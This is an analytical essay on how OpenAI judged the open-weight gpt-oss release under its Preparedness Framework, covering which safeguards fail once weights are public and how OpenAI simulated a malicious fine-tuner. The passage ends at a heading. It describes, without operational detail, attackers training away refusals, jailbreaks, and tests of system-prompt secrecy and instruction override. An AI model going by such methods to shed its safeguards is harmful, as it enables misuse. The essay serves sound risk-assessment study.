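# How OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to the open-weight gpt-oss models

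## The gpt-oss release and the terms needed to follow it

gpt-oss is a pair of language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025. They are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download them, run them on their own hardware and alter them. OpenAI had not released a language model this way since GPT-2 in 2019. It kept the later ones on its own servers and sold access to them.

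The release was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Under that policy, OpenAI may deploy a model that could significantly help someone cause mass harm only if safeguards keep the risk low enough. Most of the safeguards it describes are things a company does while it runs a model, such as watching for dangerous requests, blocking answers, banning accounts and checking who its customers are. These don't work on a copy running on someone else's computer. The copy keeps its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but that person can remove the habit with further training. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the accompanying technical document, that it can neither add protections nor revoke access once the models are released.

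So OpenAI could not rely on safeguards to justify the release. It argued instead that gpt-oss would not be capable enough to need them, even if a skilled and well-funded attacker retrained it.

### What OpenAI released

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers set during training, called weights or parameters. Software uses these weights to predict what comes next in a piece of text, so having a copy of them amounts to having the model. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights, and customers send text to its servers and get text back.

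Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (Reuters, 2025) makes the usual distinction that an open-source developer provides the complete source code, training data and methods as well as the weights. OpenAI withheld its training data and much of its method. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports the view of Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known components so that it could release a useful model without revealing trade secrets.

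OpenAI released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute them, including commercially. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion. Both have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each layer contains many parallel sub-networks but uses only four of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The larger model therefore uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token. OpenAI also compressed most of the weights to little more than four bits each, so the larger model fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and the smaller one needs only 16 GB, which a good laptop can provide.

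In its announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI described gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, as nearly on a par with o4-mini, a closed reasoning model it was selling at the time. The scores in the model card mostly support that. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% and o4-mini 81.4%. The gap was wider on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, at 62.4% to 68.1%. gpt-oss-120b scored higher on HealthBench, which consists of realistic health conversations, by 57.6% to 50.1%. The announcement also said that gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini at competition programming and on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but the card has it slightly behind on both (a rating of 2622 against 2719, and 90.0% against 93.0%). It was also worse at recalling facts without a browser, answering 16.8% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly,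 against 23.4% for o4-mini.

### Training, refusals and tools

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the models learned to predict text by training on trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biology, out of this text, reusing filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The two stages together took 2.1 million processor-hours for the larger model, and anyone can download the resulting weights for free.

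The second stage, post-training, relied heavily on reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Through RL, gpt-oss learned to write out a long chain of thought, its intermediate reasoning, before it answers. Users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and more reasoning produces better answers on most tests.

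Post-training also taught the models to use tools. They can search the web and open pages, run Python code, and call other functions that a developer connects. In one example OpenAI published, a user asked gpt-oss-120b to find leaked details of its own design, and the model called its browser more than two dozen times until it had the answer. The models' built-in knowledge stops at June 2024 and has gaps where OpenAI filtered the training data. Browsing is important when assessing their danger because it lets them look up some of what they lack.

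OpenAI used a method it calls deliberative alignment for gpt-oss's refusal training. It trained the models to decline a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice, and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying. In OpenAI's tests, the two gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini.

But refusal is a learned behaviour stored in the model's weights, and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen data or tasks, can change it. A company might fine-tune gpt-oss on its own documents to get a better in-house assistant. An attacker might reward the model for complying with harmful requests, or train it to be better at biology or hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack in the OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They criticised earlier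 open-weight releases because developers had measured how often the released version refused, which is little guide to what a determined attacker could turn it into.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary policy for measuring and guarding against severe harms its models could cause. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, applied to gpt-oss. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ordinary fraud, harassment or a ransomware attack on one hospital would fall below this threshold, and OpenAI leaves harms of that size to its other safety policies.

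The framework focuses on three "Tracked Categories" of capability. To become one, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, it must be measurable, and a threat model must show that the harm would be severe. The risk must also be net new, meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome at the same scale or cost using existing tools (OpenAI suggests those of 2021 as a baseline) without frontier AI. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy once it happens.

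OpenAI defines two capability levels in each category. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI may deploy it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of route to such harm and needs safeguards even during development.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
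|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice, meaning someone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment attached, completes the making of a biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal alone |
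| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Automates AI research fully, for instance by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

The High and Critical levels are both still in use. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical, and that the designation was for cybersecurity. In August 2025 no OpenAI model was near Critical, and the question for gpt-oss was whether it reached High.

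The biological definition of High concerns what a novice could do in the real world with the model's help. Testing this directly for every finished model would be impractical, so OpenAI starts with automated proxy tests. It sets "indicative thresholds" for these tests in advance, which are scores at which a model may have reached a capability level. A score above or below a threshold is not decisive, and OpenAI makes the final determination by judging all the evidence, including how far the tests can be trusted.

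An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), makes that judgement. It reviews the test results, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, decides on deployment. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can act without the group's participation. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can call for reports and review Leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. So when OpenAI writes that the SAG "concluded" something about gpt-oss, the finding comes from an internal group appointed by the people who decided on the release.

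### From announcement to release

In January 2025, someone in a Reddit question session asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would publish model weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released R1, an open reasoning model that rivalled American ones at much lower cost. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not everyone at the company agreed and the matter was not its highest priority. The programmer Simon Willison preserved the answer on his blog.

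Two months later it had become a higher priority. On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model "in the coming months". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025), he promised to evaluate it under the Preparedness Framework like any other model, and to do extra work because people would modify it after release. OpenAI published version 2 of the framework two weeks later.

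The model was due by the end of June. On 10 June Altman postponed it to later in the summer, saying the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed more time, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025). On Friday 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he wrote that it would be delayed again, this time because OpenAI needed to run further safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He did not name the areas or give a new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quoted his explanation that weights, once out, "can't be pulled back". The OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark made the same point, saying "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

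Less than a week later, ChatGPT Agent, which can browse, run code and act on a user's behalf, became the first product OpenAI classified as High. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* (2025) dates the announcement to 17 July. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it was treating the launch as High as a precaution and had activated the corresponding safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI could previously say its models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities, and that it was now relying on safeguards for the first time.

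gpt-oss followed on 5 August. GPT-5 came out two days after that, and OpenAI treated its reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry too, on the same precautionary grounds and in nearly the same words, according to the *GPT‑5 system card*.

OpenAI made three decisions about biological risk within three weeks. When it was unsure about ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it could treat them as High as a precaution and release them with safeguards. But treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not releasing it at all, because it was an open-weight model.

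### Why OpenAI wanted an open model

Some of OpenAI's reasons for the release were commercial. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said at the time of the March announcement that startups and developers had asked for things a hosted model handles badly, including custom fine-tuning for specialised tasks, running a model on their own premises, and full control over data (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its August announcement, OpenAI added that open models lower the barrier for emerging markets and for smaller organisations that cannot afford proprietary ones. It also hoped the models would help safety research. It had put no direct training pressure on their chains of thought, so that outside researchers could study whether reading them helps catch misbehaviour.

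Competition from China was the other major reason for the release. DeepSeek's success had led Chinese companies to release a series of open models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Altman told reporters that without an OpenAI release, the world was going to build mostly on Chinese open models. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sounds alarm on China's next gen AI advances*, citing CNBC, reports him saying that this was not the only factor but that it "loomed large". On release day he spoke of an open AI stack "created in the United States, based on democratic values".

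Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had described the general incentive a few weeks earlier. She argued that a company at the frontier has every reason to sell access to its models, while a company that is behind can give models away to show how advanced it is and to win goodwill (Gordon, 2025, *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*). OpenAI was in both positions, leading with closed models and trailing with open ones, and it released a model of each kind in the same week.

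Given these motives, OpenAI was judging the safety of a release that it considered strategically important and had been promising publicly for four months. The motives are not evidence of whether gpt-oss was dangerous.

Goldman reported that OpenAI declined to publish benchmark comparisons between gpt-oss and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and left others to run them. But the model card does compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 on one subject, hazardous biology.

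### The two questions in the model card

OpenAI first ran its automated tests on gpt-oss-120b as released and found the model below the indicative thresholds for High in all three Tracked Categories. This result might have been enough for a closed model, but it did not address the main worry about a model that anyone can retrain, so OpenAI set itself two further questions.

One question was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. To find out, OpenAI's researchers trained the most dangerous versions they could, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High in either domain, even when trained with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI left self-improvement out of this exercise because it judged that the model was not close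 to High there and that a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to change that.

The other question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general. OpenAI again concluded that it would not, because on most of its tests at least one existing open model already scored close to gpt-oss. It asked this question only about biology, the domain in which gpt-oss-120b was most capable.

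The two questions can have different answers. Whether a fine-tuned gpt-oss reaches High is a question of absolute risk, so the answer doesn't depend on other open models. Whether it advances the frontier is a question of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, so the answer depends on what DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had published by August 2025. A model could stay below High and still be more useful to a would-be poisoner than any earlier open model, or it could reach High and add very little risk because equally capable models were already free to download.

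The question about High matters more for the release decision. The framework requires safeguards only for models that reach that level, and OpenAI had few safeguards for gpt-oss that would still work after people downloaded it.

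## What the framework requires when model weights are released

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has no section on open-weight models. It mentions releasing weights three times in 21 pages: as a change that can warrant a new assessment, as a reason to test a model differently, and as an entry in a table of possible safeguards. None of these passages is a rule about when OpenAI may publish weights. Readers have to infer one by applying the general requirements for High models to a model that OpenAI no longer controls.

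### Assessing and testing a model before its weights go out

The framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability level whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with. One example in Section 3.2 is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the change means OpenAI's earlier reports on the model no longer reasonably apply.

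OpenAI writes up to two reports on a model. A Capabilities Report collects the test results. A Safeguards Report sets out each way the model could lead to severe harm, the protections against it, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. Releasing weights can make both out of date, because the Capabilities Report on a hosted model might describe only what customers can get from it by prompting, and the Safeguards Report might rely on monitoring those customers.

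gpt-oss had no earlier reports to replace, because OpenAI had never sold access to it. It came under the framework as a new deployment. In the model card OpenAI used the same "plausible chance" standard to decide where to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning.

Under Section 3.1, OpenAI's tests should come close to showing everything the attacker in its threat model could get a model to do. For any model, that means using the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. OpenAI adds that testers should adjust these measures to the access people will have, and its one example is "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

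That example is the framework's only instruction on testing open-weight models. OpenAI does not specify the computing power, data or training methods testers should use, so a brief, half-hearted fine-tuning run would arguably satisfy the wording. In its model card, OpenAI quotes a more demanding standard from its earlier comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. There, OpenAI argued that developers should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Meeting this standard requires testing more than one kind of modification, but OpenAI still decides what is reasonable and feasible. Under the framework, any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what the model can do, however hard the testers try.

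### Which safeguards survive publication

If the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) finds that a model is High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI has to protect it against malicious users before deploying it externally. OpenAI must show that at least one of three claims deals with every plausible known route to severe harm:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, for instance because it refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks.
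- **Usage monitoring:** if the model does help, people and automated systems catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who get access will not use the model to cause severe harm.

An appendix lists example safeguards for each claim and separately sets out the security controls that High models need. OpenAI calls the safeguards illustrative, so others could qualify. But nearly all the listed safeguards stop working or become easy to remove once the weights are public.

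| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Robustness: refusal training and jailbreak resistance | Comes with the model, but anyone can train it away |
| Robustness: filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or making the model unlearn it | Comes with the model, and an attacker has to put the knowledge back or look it up |
| Robustness: steering the model's internal activity while it runs | Stops, because whoever runs the model controls the software |
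| Usage monitoring: scanning requests and answers, blocking them, banning users | Stops, unless a company that hosts the model does it |
| Trust-based access: identity checks, gradual roll-out, rate limits | Stops, because anyone can download the model |
| Trust-based access: special usage policies | Remains on paper, but OpenAI cannot cut off people who ignore it |
| Security controls that keep the weights from being stolen | No longer matter for the published weights |

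Data filtering is the one safeguard on the list that travels with the model and that an attacker cannot simply train away. A model that has learned something dangerous and has also learned not to reveal it still holds the knowledge, and a little training in compliance can bring it out. If the model never saw the material, the attacker has to find it first. (Unlearning, which OpenAI puts in the same entry, aims at the same result after the model has already seen the material, so traces may remain.)

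The OpenAI model card mentions the filter for hazardous biology but describes no comparable filter for hacking, where much of the relevant knowledge is also ordinary programming knowledge. When OpenAI simulated an attacker in biology, it trained gpt-oss to browse the web and gave the model additional data from human experts. Both are obvious ways to make up for what the filter had removed.

Some usage monitoring is still possible, because many people use open-weight models through companies that host them, and those companies can scan requests as OpenAI does. In the model card, OpenAI tells developers that they may need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections built into its own products. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to put instructions from whoever runs a service above those from its users, which helps developers enforce their own rules, but gpt-oss-120b did worse at this than o4-mini. It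 kept a hidden system prompt secret in 83.2% of tests, against 99.3% for o4-mini, and resisted a user's attempt to override its instructions in 78.0%, against 91.7%. Developers can fine-tune the model to do better. An attacker can still avoid monitored services by running the model privately.

The framework's third mention of weights is in its entry on trust-based access. OpenAI lists "releasing weights" among the access conditions it can vary from one user to another, alongside rate limits and permission to fine-tune. Withholding weights is therefore a safeguard in the framework. For example, OpenAI could give the weights of a dangerous model to a vetted laboratory and let everyone else use it only through a monitored service. When it publishes weights for everyone, it gives up this safeguard and can no longer enforce the other conditions.

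The security controls are the hardest part of the framework to reconcile with an open release. OpenAI requires them for models that reach High in any of the three Tracked Categories, and for self-improvement they are the only requirement at that level. They include layered defences, multi-factor authentication and regular audits, and access to models "must be strictly limited". One purpose is to stop someone from stealing the weights and running the model without OpenAI's other safeguards. Publishing the weights would let anyone run the model that way. The controls would still be useful for anything OpenAI did not release, such as the maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss.

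OpenAI also cannot correct mistakes in copies of the model that people already have. Under the framework, it will review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing, and it measures how well they work partly by how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak. It could publish an improved gpt-oss, but people could keep using the old one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, treats biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes, at least for models that a company offers through its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. OpenAI might still hear about small-scale misuse of gpt-oss, but it could not withdraw the model.

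### Why the case for release had to rest on capability

Under version 2, the SAG judges a release by the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of version 2, calls this the "residual risk". Judging releases this way is known as post-mitigation reasoning. A very capable model can pass if its safeguards are good enough, as ChatGPT Agent did.

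The same reasoning gives a different result for open weights. Suppose an attacker has downloaded the model, removed its refusals and trained it further in biology. OpenAI can't subtract anything from its risk estimate for monitoring or identity checks, because neither applies to that copy. The risk after safeguards is therefore close to the risk posed by the attacker's version. Subtracting something for data filtering would count it twice, because the attacker's version has had the same filtering and any protection it gives already shows up as lower scores when OpenAI tests that version.

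In the change log for version 2 of the framework, OpenAI remarks that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". That is true of a model OpenAI hosts, because good monitoring can reduce the risk even if the model is very capable. An open-weight model has little protection beyond its limited capability, so OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss depended on the models staying below the High capability threshold.

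Version 2 is rather coarse below the High threshold, where it has no separate levels. The 2023 framework had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, but OpenAI dropped the lower two because they had played no operational part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, concedes that the two levels may have had no practical function but argues that they helped people think about how dangerous different models were. They might also have had a practical use for open weights, because an attacker would need to improve a model just below High much less than a far weaker one to reach the threshold. Under Version 2, OpenAI may publish either model without further safeguards.

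### Could OpenAI publish the weights of a High model?

Version 2 does not expressly forbid such a release. Either the SAG would have to be confident that safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, or OpenAI's leadership would have to go ahead without a favourable recommendation, which the framework allows. It is harder to say what argument the SAG could accept.

OpenAI could not rely on usage monitoring, for the reasons already given. Trust-based access might justify giving the weights to a few vetted organisations, but that would not be an open release, and it would have to trust each organisation to keep the weights secure.

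Robustness looks more promising because filtering and unlearning act on the model itself, but a robustness claim still depends on what the model can do after fine-tuning. Under Section 3.1, OpenAI fine-tunes a model before judging its capability if it plans to release the weights. If researchers removed dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that no plausible attacker could restore it, the model would be safe to publish, but this test would also put it below High. If fine-tuning could restore the dangerous capability, the robustness claim would fail.

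The text can be read more loosely in two ways. The first relies on the word "sufficiently". OpenAI never says how much risk is acceptable, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "sufficiently minimize" gives almost no guidance, since the phrase would fairly describe the right standard at any level of danger. The SAG could in principle decide that a High model's refusals were enough protection, but it would have to ignore how easily fine-tuning removes them. The second relies on a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only under conditions that include staying more protective than that developer.

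The security controls are hard to reconcile with either reading, because it would be odd for OpenAI to strictly limit access to a model's weights and then post them on the internet. The controls might apply only until release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later companion policy written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, gives some support for this. It lists protections for "unreleased model weights" and includes a model's "release and distribution strategy" among the factors to consider when choosing safeguards. But dropping the security controls on release would not supply the missing protection against misuse, and under that policy too, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

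The Preparedness Framework does not rule out releasing the weights of a High capability model, but none of the safeguards it lists would justify doing so. When safeguards fall short, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may also recommend different deployment conditions. For a High capability model, the obvious recommendation would be to host it instead of releasing its weights.

When OpenAI argued in September 2026 that Astra, a hosted model and its first rated Critical, was safe to release, it relied on refusals, classifiers that check for misuse, monitoring that can stop the model's actions, stricter treatment of riskier accounts, and limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Of these safeguards, only the refusals would come with a downloaded copy. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so some requests got through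 even before any fine-tuning, and the other safeguards had to catch them.

OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company believes the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. The changes OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment. The announcement does not mention open weights.

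### How the 2023 framework handled the same problem

Under the first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) published as a beta in December 2023, the company would run the same tests on each model twice, first without safeguards to get a "pre-mitigation" score and then with them to get a "post-mitigation" score. It could deploy the model only if the post-mitigation score was Medium or lower.

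This method has a weakness for open-weight models. A model capable of explaining how to make a biological weapon might score High before refusal training and Low afterwards, and so qualify for deployment. Someone who downloaded it and removed the refusals would then have the High version. The 2023 text partly addresses this, because OpenAI also promised to look for the "worst known case" in its post-mitigation tests. OpenAI did not specify whether that included fine-tuning by an attacker. If it did, an open-weight model would get nearly the same score before and after mitigation.

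Re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model was unreliable for hosted models as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, so the model gets a reassuring score even though users can get round the safeguards with jailbreaks. OpenAI itself called the method a "flawed approach" in the version 2 change log, and it now tests the capability without refusals and assesses each safeguard separately. This is an improvement for open-weight models too, because a model's refusals no longer hide its capability and a reviewer can see at once that most of the safeguards on the list are missing.

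The older text was stricter on two points. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, with no safeguards, whether or not it planned to release the models' weights. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ignored that part of the promise. Version 2 mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when OpenAI will release weights. OpenAI did carry out the tests for gpt-oss.

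OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that securing a model that reached High before safeguards might require "deploying only into restricted environments", where the company could control how people used it. This is the closest either version comes to ruling out an open release of a High model, although the word "might" meant the restriction wasn't mandatory. Version 2 has no equivalent sentence.

### Later models built from gpt-oss

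A decision that a model is below High also affects later models that OpenAI makes from it. In a footnote to section 3.2, OpenAI explains that if it distils, fine-tunes or quantises a model already found to be below High, the result will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. Distilling means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and quantising means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. Without a rule like this, OpenAI would have to repeat its full assessment for every small variant.

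OpenAI relied on this kind of reasoning within three months. On 29 October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, two content moderation models that it made by further training the gpt-oss models. A developer gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the release as a preview for the research and safety community, developed over several months with ROOST, which supports open tools for online safety. The new models are also open-weight, under the same Apache 2.0 licence.

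OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a technical report on the two new models, gives the company's reasoning about their worst-case risk in two sentences. OpenAI had trained the models without additional biological or cybersecurity data, so it "determined" that the August work on worst-case scenarios, in which Wallace and colleagues maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss, also applied to them. OpenAI did not mention a review by the SAG or cite the footnote, though its argument is similar to the footnote's.

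The rest of the report covers how well the models classify content and how they behave if someone uses them as ordinary chatbots, which OpenAI advises against. It includes tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, factual errors and social bias. OpenAI reported no new results for biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, and no new malicious fine-tuning.

The argument is reasonable, though limited. An attacker could already download the original gpt-oss, and learning to apply moderation policies is unlikely to teach a model much virology. The report's general-knowledge results also support the argument. On a version of the MMLU test in 14 languages, the larger model averaged 80.9% at high reasoning effort, against 81.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The training did make the larger model much better at its intended job. On OpenAI's internal moderation test, which counts an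 answer as correct only if the model gets every policy right, accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.3%.

But the footnote's exception is about increased capability, and the lack of dangerous training data is only indirect evidence that capability didn't increase. OpenAI could have checked by running its existing automated biology and cybersecurity tests on the new models. The case for the smaller model is even less direct, because the August malicious fine-tuning used gpt-oss-120b. A smaller model is probably less dangerous, but that is also an inference.

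The refusals also got somewhat worse in places. On OpenAI's harder test of disallowed content, the smaller model's score for violent illicit requests fell from 0.744 to 0.657, where 1 means it never gave an unsafe answer. This drop matters little for the worst case, since an attacker would remove the refusals anyway, but it affects people who use the model as released.

The footnote covers only OpenAI's own models. When someone else fine-tunes gpt-oss and publishes the result, the framework does not require anyone to assess it. OpenAI had to estimate the risk from those versions in advance, through the malicious fine-tuning it did before August 2025. It then used the same estimate for gpt-oss-safeguard, so if the estimate was too low, the conclusion about the newer models is unreliable as well.

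## How OpenAI simulated a malicious fine-tuner

OpenAI had recommended this kind of testing more than a year before it released gpt-oss. An executive order from President Biden had directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to review the risks and benefits of large models with widely available weights, so the agency asked for public comments in February 2024. It received more than 300 (NTIA, 2024).

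In its comment submitted on 27 March, OpenAI (2024) used its own experience to explain why open weights are harder to police. It had recently worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. If the weights of those models had been public, the hackers could have run them on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI.

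In the comment, OpenAI also wrote that developers should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify a model, a standard it later quoted in the gpt-oss model card. It said it already did some testing of this sort, and cited its study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat. It added that losing safeguards had limited consequences for the time being, since it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky.

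### Why refusal rates miss the question

Wallace and colleagues criticised earlier releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for relying on refusal rates. They grant that such tests are useful, but an attacker who can retrain a model is limited only by the model's capabilities.

A model may be able to answer many questions that it refuses. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, so that score alone didn't show whether it had the knowledge. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never refused any of OpenAI's test exercises, so its scores there already reflected its ability.

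Attackers might not need to remove the refusals, because other people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and anyone can download those as easily as the originals.

An attacker could also train the model to be more capable in a dangerous field. Wallace and colleagues note that people may do such training without malicious intent. A team that fine-tunes gpt-oss to be better at general science or network defense may also make it better at causing harm.

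### The assumed attacker

For OpenAI's simulation, Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical expertise, a good knowledge of machine learning, strong RL infrastructure, the ability to collect training data in a harmful field, and a large computing budget, for which they suggest a seven-figure sum in US dollars. They also assume the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

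That last assumption makes sense for measuring how much the release adds to the danger, because a group that could build an equally capable model would gain little from downloading gpt-oss.

The attacker, who prepares the model, is also distinct from the novice in the framework's definition of High biological capability, who uses it. The two might belong to the same group, or be strangers if the attacker posts the altered weights online. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would probably have. They treat this as a reason to regard their results as closer to an upper bound on the help a novice could get.

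OpenAI gave its simulated attacker better tools than a real one would have. It used the internal RL system that it uses to train its o-series reasoning models, along with unpublished datasets. These included the browsing data used to train Deep Research, its tool for compiling reports from the web. An outside group with the same budget would have to build substitutes, which would probably be worse.

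### What a seven-figure budget buys

The computing power used to train gpt-oss-120b gives a sense of how large the attacker's budget is. OpenAI reports that the training run took 2.1 million processor-hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia processor widely used for AI. That is equivalent to about 240 H100s running continuously for a year.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, two months after the release, to $2.35 by March 2026. For October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. Multiplying each price by 2.1 million hours gives the cost of renting enough computing power for the whole run.

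| H100 rental price | Per hour | Cost of 2.1 million hours | Share of the run that $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $3.6 million | 28% |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $4.9 million | 20% |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $5.8 million | 17% |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $7.4 million | 13% |

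Each of these totals is a seven-figure sum. An attacker with $1 million could pay for only a fraction of the run, but one with $9 million could pay for all of it at any of the four prices. So the budget is generous for an attacker who only wants to modify a finished model.

It also means that computing cost alone doesn't justify assuming the attacker couldn't train such a model from scratch. At the upper end of the range, the main obstacles must be expertise, data and the money for everything besides the final run, and these are substantial. The 2.1 million hours exclude the experiments and failed attempts that come before a successful run, and may also exclude the RL stage, since OpenAI gives the figure in the model card's section on pre-training. A newcomer would also need trillions of tokens of text and engineers who had done this before.

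In its 2024 comment, OpenAI argued that developers should assess models for catastrophic risk if creating them took hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It thought nobody should expect this of cheaper models, because the cost of assessment could discourage small developers and the risk appeared low. OpenAI hasn't published the full cost of creating gpt-oss, which would include research and staff. By the calculation above, the computing for the final run cost perhaps a hundredth of the sum in the comment, yet OpenAI still thought the model worth testing for catastrophic misuse.

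Wallace and colleagues don't report how much computing power their own fine-tuning used. The seven-figure sum is what they assumed an attacker could spend, and readers cannot tell whether OpenAI spent a similar amount. OpenAI also didn't estimate how the cost of an attack might change. After outside reviewers asked for clearer assumptions about the attacker, it added some to the paper and flagged "future cost estimates" for later work.

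### How OpenAI trained the altered versions

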